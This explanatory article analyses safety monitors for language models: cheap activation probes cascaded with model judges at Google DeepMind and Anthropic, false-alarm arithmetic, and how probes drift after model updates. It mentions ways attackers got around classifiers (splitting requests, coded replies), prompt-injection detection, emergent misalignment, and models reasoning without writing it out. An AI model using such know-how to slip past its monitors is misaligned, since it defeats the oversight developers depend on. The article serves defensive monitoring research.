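A service can avoid the review by refusing every flagged request automatically, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it would turn away 10,000 harmless requests to stop 90 attacks. It can instead have each alarm trigger a second, more accurate automated check. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published tests of monitors that work this way, in which a probe that uses little compute selects the requests for a language model to examine.

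### Turning token scores into one decision

The Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues process only the user's prompt. They take activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash and score each token by passing its activation through a small neural network. A rule then combines the token scores into one score for the prompt, and the choice of rule matters most when the prompt is long.

Take an invented prompt with a harmful passage of 20 tokens. Each of those tokens scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alarm if the combined score is at least 0. The last column describes a harmless prompt in which a single token scores 5 by accident:

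| Rule | 40 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | Harmless, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 2.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention-weighted average | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Highest token | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens in a row | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | −0.4 |

A plain average misses the harmful passage once harmless text outweighs it. An attention probe gives suspicious tokens more weight. In this example the weight is e raised to the token's score, so a harmful token counts about 400 (e⁶) times as much as an ordinary one. That is enough to detect the passage in a text of 1,000 tokens, but at 100,000 the ordinary tokens outweigh it.

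Taking the highest token score solves the problem of length, but a longer prompt has more chances to contain a stray high score. The rolling average solves both problems. In a ten-token window, one stray token scoring 5 and nine ordinary tokens scoring −1 average (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4, which raises no alarm. A high-scoring passage of 20 tokens fills the whole window, so ordinary tokens don't dilute its average.

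The same pattern appears in the results for Gemini, where the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99.1% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, and an attention probe missed 87.9%. A probe that uses the highest-scoring token in each head missed 0.4%, but it flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them.

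Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

The training set for this probe had about 3,200 prompts, none of them long. Adding long prompts to the training set of an attention probe also works, but it cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. A better rule for combining scores therefore made most of the long-prompt data unnecessary.

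### Error rates in the Gemini tests

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on validation data and compared all the monitors by a weighted average of their error rates:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ·eᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one group of prompts. Its weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, which the researchers regard as more acceptable. The table gives the main results, with the weighted error as published:

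| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed attacks disguised as stories | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
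| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Rolling-window probe, using the highest token | 0.5% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 22.0% | 23.0% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
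| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Averaging linear probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

Kramár and colleagues report a weighted error of 2.50% for the rolling-window probe when it uses the highest token. Flash and Pro have lower errors, and only Flash Lite has a higher one. These figures contradict the paper's statement that the probe outperforms all the language models in this setting.

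The published errors also don't follow from the stated weights. They match a weight of 2 for missed attacks instead of 5. With a weight of 5, the error rates in the paper give weighted errors of 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for the rolling-window probe that uses the highest token, 4.1% for Pro and 4.2% for the selected probe. Flash still has the lowest error, but one probe now beats Pro. Most of these gaps are small compared with the uncertainty, so the safest conclusion is that the best probes perform almost as well as a good prompted model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

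The language models were a reasonable baseline. The researchers tried eight other prompts for them, and none produced both fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks than the original prompt.

Choosing fixed weights means judging how harmful each type of error is. Weights of 5 and 50 imply that the harm from a missed attack, multiplied by the share of requests that are harmful, is a tenth of the harm from a false alarm. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, these weights treat a missed attack as being as bad as 10,000 false alarms. That ratio may be right for a serious cyberattack but too high for a minor breach of a company's rules.

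The weights also determine the threshold. An earlier version of the metric gave missed attacks a fifth as much weight, and the probe selected under it flagged only 0.2% of short ordinary prompts but missed 10% of long attacks and 70% of those disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues changed the weights because so many attacks were missed.

None of these monitors could safely refuse requests by itself at the volumes in the first example. At a false-positive rate of 0.7%, a monitor would refuse 70,000 of 10 million ordinary requests. Security professionals would be wrongly refused more often than most users, since the selected probe flagged 6.7% of short harmless security questions and Flash flagged 14.1%.

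### Sending only uncertain prompts to a language model

A cascade combines a probe with a language model. The system accepts prompts whose probe score falls below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. It sends the rest to the language model, whose verdict is final. If the probe costs almost nothing, the running cost per prompt is roughly the share of prompts between the thresholds times the price of a call to the language model.

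To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues sort the prompts by score and start with the language model judging all of them. They then move prompts to the probe from either end of the list, each time choosing the end where the probe adds the least error per language-model call avoided. The error can fall at first, because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong. For example, Flash missed 8.7% of a set of known jailbreaks, while the selected probe missed 2.4%. Flash did much better on attacks that build up over several turns.

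The best cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that 8% of prompts were sent to Flash and in another that about 3% were. The cost figure fits the lower share better, unless the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average.

The saving is well supported, since even at 8% the service calls Flash for only about one prompt in twelve. The gain in accuracy is less certain because the error bars overlap and the researchers used the test results to pick the best point on the curve, which slightly favours the cascade.

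Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Pro at every cost level, although the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens. Choosing the most capable model as the judge could therefore make a monitor more expensive and reduce its performance.

Multi-turn attacks, jailbreaks and attackers who adapt their prompts to the monitor remain unsolved problems for probes and language models alike.

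These figures come from test sets. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the monitors now running on Gemini, but those monitors' error rates on real traffic may differ.

### Anthropic's measurements on real traffic

Anthropic has measured a similar system on live requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system checked the prompt and the reply with separate language models. Attackers got around it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by asking for an answer in coded language that meant nothing without the prompt. The researchers switched to a monitor that reads the prompt and the reply together while Claude is still writing.

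This made the monitor more expensive to run, and most of the paper is about reducing that cost. In the final system, a linear probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at each token. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task examines the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the smaller model's. Unlike the Gemini cascade, this system never refuses a request based on the probe alone.

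A probe that works during the reply is harder to train, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may start with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling them harmless. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training loss to

loss = Σ wₜ·ℓₜ, with wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's average score over the 16 tokens up to token t, ℓₜ is the classification error at that point and τ, which they set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. The sum in the denominator runs over all positions s. A position with an average score of 3 gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of one with a score of −2. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore hardly affects the loss. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm weighs heavily, as it should when one alarm cuts off the reply.

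Averaging over 16 tokens keeps a single odd token from triggering an alarm, much as the windows do in the Gemini probe. In production, the system instead updates a running average at every token, so it has to store only one number.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information. They set each monitor's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public dataset of chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching the monitor trained from Haiku 4.5 and beating a monitor about a third of that size. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is a good reason to have a second stage.

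Combining the probe with the Haiku monitor worked better than either alone and better than combining two language models. The two language models had more closely correlated scores, so they tended to miss the same attacks. The researchers tuned the weights of each combination on the test set, but equal weights did almost as well, so tuning probably doesn't explain the gain.

The paper compares four systems. Its compute figures are relative to the previous system, and an attack counts as serious if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

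| System | Compute | Serious attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One language model reading prompt and reply | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the old monitor's cost, not of the cost of running Claude. In an earlier Anthropic paper, monitors cost 23% as much as running the model. If the previous system in the table cost about as much, the new one adds roughly 0.8% to the cost of running the model. In July 2026 Srikumar and Nguyen still cited an overhead of more than 20% as an obstacle to monitoring AI agents. Cheap first-stage probes have largely removed that obstacle for companies that run their own models, but a company that buys access to someone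 else's model usually can't use them because it can't read the activations.

The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the monitors scored live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. For every 10 million requests, that is about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. A rate of 5.5% would be far too high if the probe refused those requests itself, but it only passes them to a second model to check. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so at most 5,000 of every 10 million requests would be wrongly refused.

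Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for its original system. Most of that improvement came before the probe was added. The previous system in the table already refused only 0.073% of requests, and the two intermediate systems refused fewer than the final one. The probe cut compute to an eighth of what the earlier cascade used, but led to a few more refusals.

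The evidence for better protection is weaker. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and made about 198,000 attempts, but the rate in the table is based on a single serious attack. The 95% interval for one event runs from 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the previous system's rate. Nobody found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. That is encouraging, although skilled attackers outside the official programme had found such methods against the earlier cascade.

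### Repeated checks and too few test cases

A chatbot monitor may check a request once or follow a single reply. An agent can take dozens of steps to complete one task, and a monitor that checks every step has dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out the effect. If each check has a false-positive rate of p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

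1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 22.6% after five checks, 40.1% after ten and 64.2% after 20. Even at 0.05% per step, an agent that takes 100 steps would trigger a false alarm in about 5% of harmless tasks. Scores within one task usually resemble each other, so the true figure may be lower. Engineers have to measure it by counting false alarms per task, because they can't calculate it from the error rate per step.

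A low false-positive rate is also hard to establish. Suppose an engineer collects m harmless cases and sets the threshold just above the highest score among them. The true false-positive rate exceeds 5% only if all m scores happen to come from the lower 95% of harmless scores, and the chance of that is 0.95ᵐ. For this chance to be at most 5%, m must be at least 59. The same calculation gives other targets:

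| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

These are minimums, and they don't guarantee how many attacks the monitor will catch. The cases also have to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. Anthropic and Google can draw on millions of ordinary requests, but a company that has just started using an agent for its own paperwork may have a few dozen.

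Gao applied this standard to monitors for four tasks: recognising high-stakes requests, predicting that a model will refuse, predicting that an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, and predicting that an agent will fail at a task in a web browser. Most of the monitors in the table combine activations with text. Gao set the thresholds so that the false-positive rate should stay below 5% or 10%, then measured both error rates on new cases:

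| Task | AUC | Detection, 5% limit | False positives, 5% limit | Detection, 10% limit | False positives, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Hidden instructions | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Hidden instructions, average activation only | 0.922 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
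| Browser tasks | 0.871 | no valid threshold | – | no valid threshold | – |

The monitor that used only the average activation had an AUC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases where the agent obeyed the hidden instructions. A few harmless cases with very high scores force the threshold above the scores of most attacks, while hardly affecting the AUC.

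Gao also found the reverse when training the refusal monitor to do well only at false-positive rates below 10%. This lowered its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% limit from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection much worse, so the method isn't reliable. Still, the 10% result shows that the monitor with the highest AUC may not be the best one at a given false-positive limit.

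The poor results have different causes. For high-stakes requests, Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold, so the threshold was very conservative. The actual false-positive rate was 0.7%, far below the limit, so more cases would probably have allowed a lower threshold and better detection. The browser tasks provided only 23 harmless cases, fewer than the 29 that a 10% limit requires, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and its lack of false alarms is not evidence of accuracy.

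With the hidden instructions, the test cases differed from those used to set the threshold. Gao had enough harmless cases for a 10% limit, but the false-positive rate on the test was 20%. A monitor that read only text also reached 20%, so the problem isn't specific to activations. The study used one 7-billion-parameter agent and one type of attack on this task, and counted an alarm on any of ten attempts, which is stricter than most real uses. Its error rates are therefore weak evidence about other agents, but the arithmetic of repeated checks and small samples applies to any monitor.

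False alarms can also be concentrated in one tool, which an average rate doesn't show. At the 5% limit, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but both of its false alarms involved the workplace chat tool Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Staff who work mainly in Slack would find the monitor far more disruptive than the average suggests.

Adding activations improved detection on two of the four tasks. For high-stakes requests at the 5% limit, adding them to a simple text classifier raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 15 to 43 points. For refusals, the gain was 10.6 points. Reading the activations slowed a batch of eight requests by less than 0.1%.

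### Alarms that come too late

A monitor that reads a reply token by token might raise an alarm only after a failure has begun, too late to prevent it, and a detection rate for whole replies would not show this. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) proposes a test for replies in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. The researchers record the token at which each failure starts and set the threshold so that only a fixed share of healthy replies raises an alarm. They then check how often the alarm comes before the failure.

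A monitor's early alarms need to be compared with alarms at random positions, calibrated to the same share of false alarms, because an alarm can come early by chance. If a failure starts at token 800 of a 1,000-token reply, an alarm at a random position comes before it about 80% of the time. A monitor that gives early warning in 80% of such cases therefore has not shown that it can predict the failure.

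How much an alarm's timing matters depends on what it has to stop. Anthropic's system can cut off a reply partway through, so a slightly late alarm still blocks the rest of the answer. An agent can't always undo a file deletion or a payment, so its monitor has to raise the alarm before the agent acts.

### How far companies rely on their monitors

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can still prevent or limit harm. OpenAI monitors most internal and external uses of its frontier models, including all internal uses that involve tools. How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, and 10% if they missed the same attacks. This is a reason to pair a monitor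 that reads activations with one that reads text, even when they are equally accurate.

The argument is getting stronger, because text may become a less complete record of what a model is doing, and a monitor that reads only the transcript can't detect a plan that isn't written there. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

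Anthropic runs production monitors that build on tools for translating activations into text, but its interpretability team judged in December 2026 that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, according to Lindsey. The team wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Labelled examples of such behaviour are much harder to collect than questions about weapons, and nobody can measure a false-negative rate without them.

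## How model updates affect what a monitor can detect

The error rates that Google DeepMind and Anthropic measured apply to the versions of Gemini and Claude they tested. How well a frozen probe works after an update depends on how the update changes the activations the probe reads.

### Why training can move a signal

An engineer fits a linear probe to one version of a model by finding a direction along which the activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ. Further training changes the model's weights and therefore its activations for the same prompts, so the two groups may now differ along another direction. Any difference at right angles to the probe's original direction does not affect its score.

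In an idealised case, the activations of the two groups form round clouds of equal spread, and the probe reads along the line between their centres. Its AUC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the centres along the probe's direction, measured in units of the spread, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the centres are 2 units apart and an update rotates the line between them by an angle θ. Then d falls to 2·cos θ:

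| Rotation | Distance along the old direction | AUC of the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A retrained probe would have an AUC of 0.92 in every row, because the clouds are as far apart as before. Researchers call this kind of change representational drift. If training had instead erased the information, the clouds would overlap completely and retraining the probe would not help.

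### Kinds of update

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples and can change every weight. Developers use it to turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat assistant. This post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues and may continue with reinforcement learning and training on people's preferences.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, which form an adapter. The model then uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 parameters, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. An engineer can keep the adapter separate or merge it into W.

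Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. QLoRA trains an adapter on a quantized model. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

### Frozen probes after twelve updates

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes on two small open chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The four monitors were trained to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests a model should refuse, as opposed to harmless ones with similar wording. Each monitor had up to 1,000 labelled prompts, with 70% used for training. The probes read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and each probe had five versions trained on different subsamples.

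The twelve updates were five forms of quantization, three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and removing personal information), the same adapters merged into the weights, and a QLoRA safety adapter. Three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations.

Duan set the criteria before the full run. A probe was eligible if its AUC on the original model was at least 0.75. After the update, an AUC drop of 0.05 or more counted as large, and an AUC below 0.70 counted as a failure.

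| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits with a standard library | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
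| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Separate and merged adapters did almost the same damage, so the cause is the change in weights rather than how the engineer loads the adapter. The contrast with quantization held when the cutoff for a large drop varied from 0.03 to 0.07. The share of large drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of adapter.

The 2,520 results are not independent, because they come from only 84 combinations of model, monitor and update, each measured 30 times. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is too wide for this to matter, but smaller differences, such as the one between QLoRA and LoRA, are less certain. All the QLoRA results come from a safety adapter, while the LoRA figures average over three adapters. Harmfulness probes lost more after safety training than after privacy training, so the choice of adapter may explain the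 higher figure for QLoRA, which Duan describes as especially damaging.

### Differences between monitors

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

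These rates include the quantized models, which had only 16 large drops in total. On the fine-tuned models alone, at least 82% of the privacy results were large drops, compared with at most 12% of the refusal results.

The AUC scale exaggerates this contrast, because a probe with an AUC near 1 can lose a lot of separation before its AUC falls by much. In the idealised model above, a fall of 0.05 requires losing about 35% of the distance between the clouds for a probe that starts at 0.993, but only 19% for one that starts at 0.848. But the scale accounts for only part of the difference, because the median changes correspond to losses of roughly 30% for privacy and 8% for refusal.

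Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of the text, and that training disturbs such details more easily than a broad theme such as harm. The privacy adapter, which the benchmark tested both unmerged and merged into the models, also changed how the models handle personal information. But the refusal probes mostly still worked with the safety adapter, so training on a behaviour doesn't always break its monitor.

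AUC can also understate the damage to a monitor that must raise very few false alarms. For high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. The 12-point drop is a noisy estimate because 1% of about 150 harmless test prompts is one or two prompts.

### Evidence of drift

Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cases to test whether fine-tuning had erased the information. The retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so most of the information was still there, and the frozen probes were using an outdated direction. Safety adapters trained from three different seeds caused similar losses, so the losses are unlikely to come from one unusual training run.

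Post-training can make information easier for probes to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared truth probes on several published training stages of the open model OLMo-3. Probes trained on the post-trained versions made fewer errors than those trained on the base model, regardless of how many labels they had. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probes for information given in the prompt were 79% accurate on the base version of OLMo-2 7B and 95% accurate after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages barely changed this. A frozen probe could therefore keep its original AUC and still perform worse than a newly trained one.

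### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also trained models to predict how an update would change a monitor's AUC before anyone tests the updated model. The inputs were the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original error rates, and measures such as the distance between the two classes. The baselines were lookup tables of average AUC losses, such as the average for each type of update at each layer.

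The scores measure how closely the predicted order of losses matched the true order, with 1 being a perfect match. When the training data left out a family of updates, the best predictor scored 0.72 and the best table 0.58. When it left out one of the two language models, the scores were 0.67 and 0.64, a gain smaller than Duan's target of 0.05. The predictor is therefore least useful to a company that moves its monitors to a model it has not studied.

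When engineers could recheck only 30% of the probes, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler ways of choosing which probes to recheck. The predictor would help a company that hosts hundreds of customers' adapters. A company with a few monitors and a stored set of labelled prompts can test every monitor, since running a few hundred prompts takes little compute.

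### Realigning activations without labels

Realignment tries to restore a frozen probe without new labels. An engineer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and finds a matrix A that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones, for instance by minimising

Σ ‖A·h′ᵢ − hᵢ‖²

where hᵢ is the old model's activation for prompt i and h′ᵢ is the new model's. The probe then reads A·h′ instead of h′. Since w·(A·h′) = (Aᵀw)·h′, the engineer can build the correction into the probe's weights, and the monitor costs no more to run. The engineer does need the old model, or its saved activations, to fit the matrix.

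Of the 216 combinations Duan tested, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. This standard was lenient, but the results were often much better. The privacy probes returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harmfulness probes to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so correctly matching old and new activations was essential.

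Shire and Kim (2026) found in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that realignment can restore the ranking of prompts without restoring the false-positive rate at the old threshold. Measuring whether realignment restored detection also requires labelled harmful prompts. A company that still has its labels can use them to retrain the probe and test the result. Realignment is more useful when the labels are gone or describe private data that the company could not keep.

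### Probes that survived larger updates

Probes have also kept working after updates much larger than LoRA adapters. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 using 800,000 samples, and the other was the chat model from the base model's developer.

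The probes learned from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words such as "kill". Tsatsos tested them on types of XSTest prompt left out of training, and on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous:

| | Distilled models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the direction from safe to unsafe prompts | 31° to 35° | 17° to 34° |
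| Change in AUC on XSTest | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.006 to +0.027 |
| Change in AUC on OR-Bench | −0.015 to +0.042 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

Under distillation, directions unrelated to safety rotated about as much as safety-related ones, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. The probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% expected under the idealised model.

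A probe can remain better at separating safe from unsafe prompts than the angle of rotation predicts, because its direction may differ from the line between the two groups. Suppose the probe's direction is (1, 0, 0) and the line from safe to unsafe prompts points along (0.8, 0.6, 0). If an update turns that line to (0.8, 0, 0.6), it rotates by about 50°, but its component along the probe's direction is still 0.8. If the spread of the scores also stays the same, the AUC doesn't change.

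The results don't rule out a moderate loss. The confidence intervals for the distilled models on XSTest extend as low as −0.045, and Tsatsos notes that they are too narrow because the test folds share training data. The probes' AUC on OR-Bench was also modest to begin with, from 0.67 to 0.84. In all eight cases, probes trained on the successor models did better than the original probes had on the base models, so reusing the originals gave up some improvement. Even with a stable AUC, the probes raised more false alarms on the distilled models, flagging 38–68% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 29–42%.

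Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as figures such as Charles Darwin and checked whether it came to represent their outdated beliefs as true. They trained LoRA adapters on 300 questions and answers per character, then trained new truth probes on the fine-tuned models. At layer 30, the old and new probe directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 (an angle of 14°). The two probes ranked 14,400 statements run through the Darwin model almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

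The figure of 0.97 describes one kind of training at one layer, and other kinds moved the truth direction much further. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for instance on bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. This reduced the similarity between probes to 0.58, an angle of about 55°, at layer 56. A more thorough method of training a character reduced it to 0.40 at that layer, while ordinary role-play training gave 0.82.

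The frozen probe was still useful after these rotations. For emergent misalignment, it showed false statements shifting towards "true" at least as much as the retrained probes did. For the thorough character training, it confirmed that the model rated the character's false beliefs as more true, but not that it rated modern facts as less true. An investigator who relied only on the frozen probe could have missed this second change.

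### When the direction moves during training

Probe directions seem to change most when a base model is first trained into an assistant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared these directions across training stages of OLMo-3. The directions found after supervised fine-tuning had a similarity of at least 0.998 to those from all later stages. The base model's directions were less similar to those of the fine-tuned versions, at 0.72 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.83 for the one with 32 billion.

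*Fighting the drift*, a study submitted in October 2026, supports the same conclusion. It compared frozen probes with probes retrained at each stage of post-training for OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3 4B. Shire and Kim report that most of the gap between them appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Realignment closed much of the gap but sometimes left the probe worse than a retrained one, or even than the original frozen probe. Realignment may therefore not always work as well as it did in the 111 repairs.

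Reinforcement learning may disturb probes less. Tsatsos left it out of the main tests because the available checkpoints had activations nearly identical to those of their base models, with a similarity of at least 0.9998.

### What could explain the conflicting results

The size of an update poorly explains how much a probe's performance changes. Shire and Kim tested frozen probes on 16 public updates, many of them full post-training, and no AUC in their 18 main comparisons changed by more than 0.006. Yet in the twelve-update benchmark, adapters with a small fraction of a model's weights caused a median loss of 0.037.

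Differences in task explain part of the conflict. The refusal monitor in Duan's benchmark, which used XSTest as Tsatsos did, was the most durable of the four. But Bakker and Louizos, whose results Shire and Kim cite, found average losses of 5 to 10 points on XSTest after applying small refusal adapters. Harmfulness probes often failed in Duan's benchmark but kept their AUC in Shire and Kim's tests, even though both used prompts from WildGuardMix.

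The choice of layer is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Duan counted results from all six layers, while an engineer would deploy a probe at the best one. But when Shire and Kim checked every second layer in their first group of updates, only two of 156 results met the benchmark's criteria for a large drop or failure.

Token position is a more promising explanation. The benchmark's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, which is normally a formatting marker just before the reply. Shire and Kim averaged over the prompt's tokens, and Tsatsos over the last eight tokens of plain text.

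*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a reason to expect more change near the reply. Laubrock asked open models whether a human or an AI had written German texts, and swapped activations between versions of the models from different stages of training. From the middle layers on, swapping activations at positions after the text carried over the change in the model's answers, but swapping them at the text itself did not. Post-training had mainly changed how the model used what it had read. A probe on the last token reads activations from the part of the prompt this change affects most.

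Shire and Kim found a similar indication when they moved their probes to the last position of the chat format. One update had changed AUC by +0.003 before the move and changed it by −0.048 after. They also changed the layer and training settings for that check, so position may not be the only cause. A direct test would apply the benchmark's adapters to probes that differ only in the tokens they read.

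A probe's design can also affect how well it works after the model changes. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, then tested them on later checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-3 7B. A small network that takes activations from every layer as input had an AUC of 0.76 on the checkpoint it was trained on and 0.75 on the last one. The AUC of a probe built as an adapter to the model's own weights fell from 0.67 to 0.57. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the adapter's dependence on weights that kept changing.

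Studies also differ in what they count as a failure. Das and Fioretto, whom Shire and Kim also cite, moved probes from Qwen2.5 7B to its chat version and found lower accuracy at most layers. For the same update, Shire and Kim found that AUC rose slightly. The tasks differed, but both results could hold even for a single probe, because a shift in all its scores can change its verdicts, and therefore its accuracy, without changing the ranking that AUC measures.

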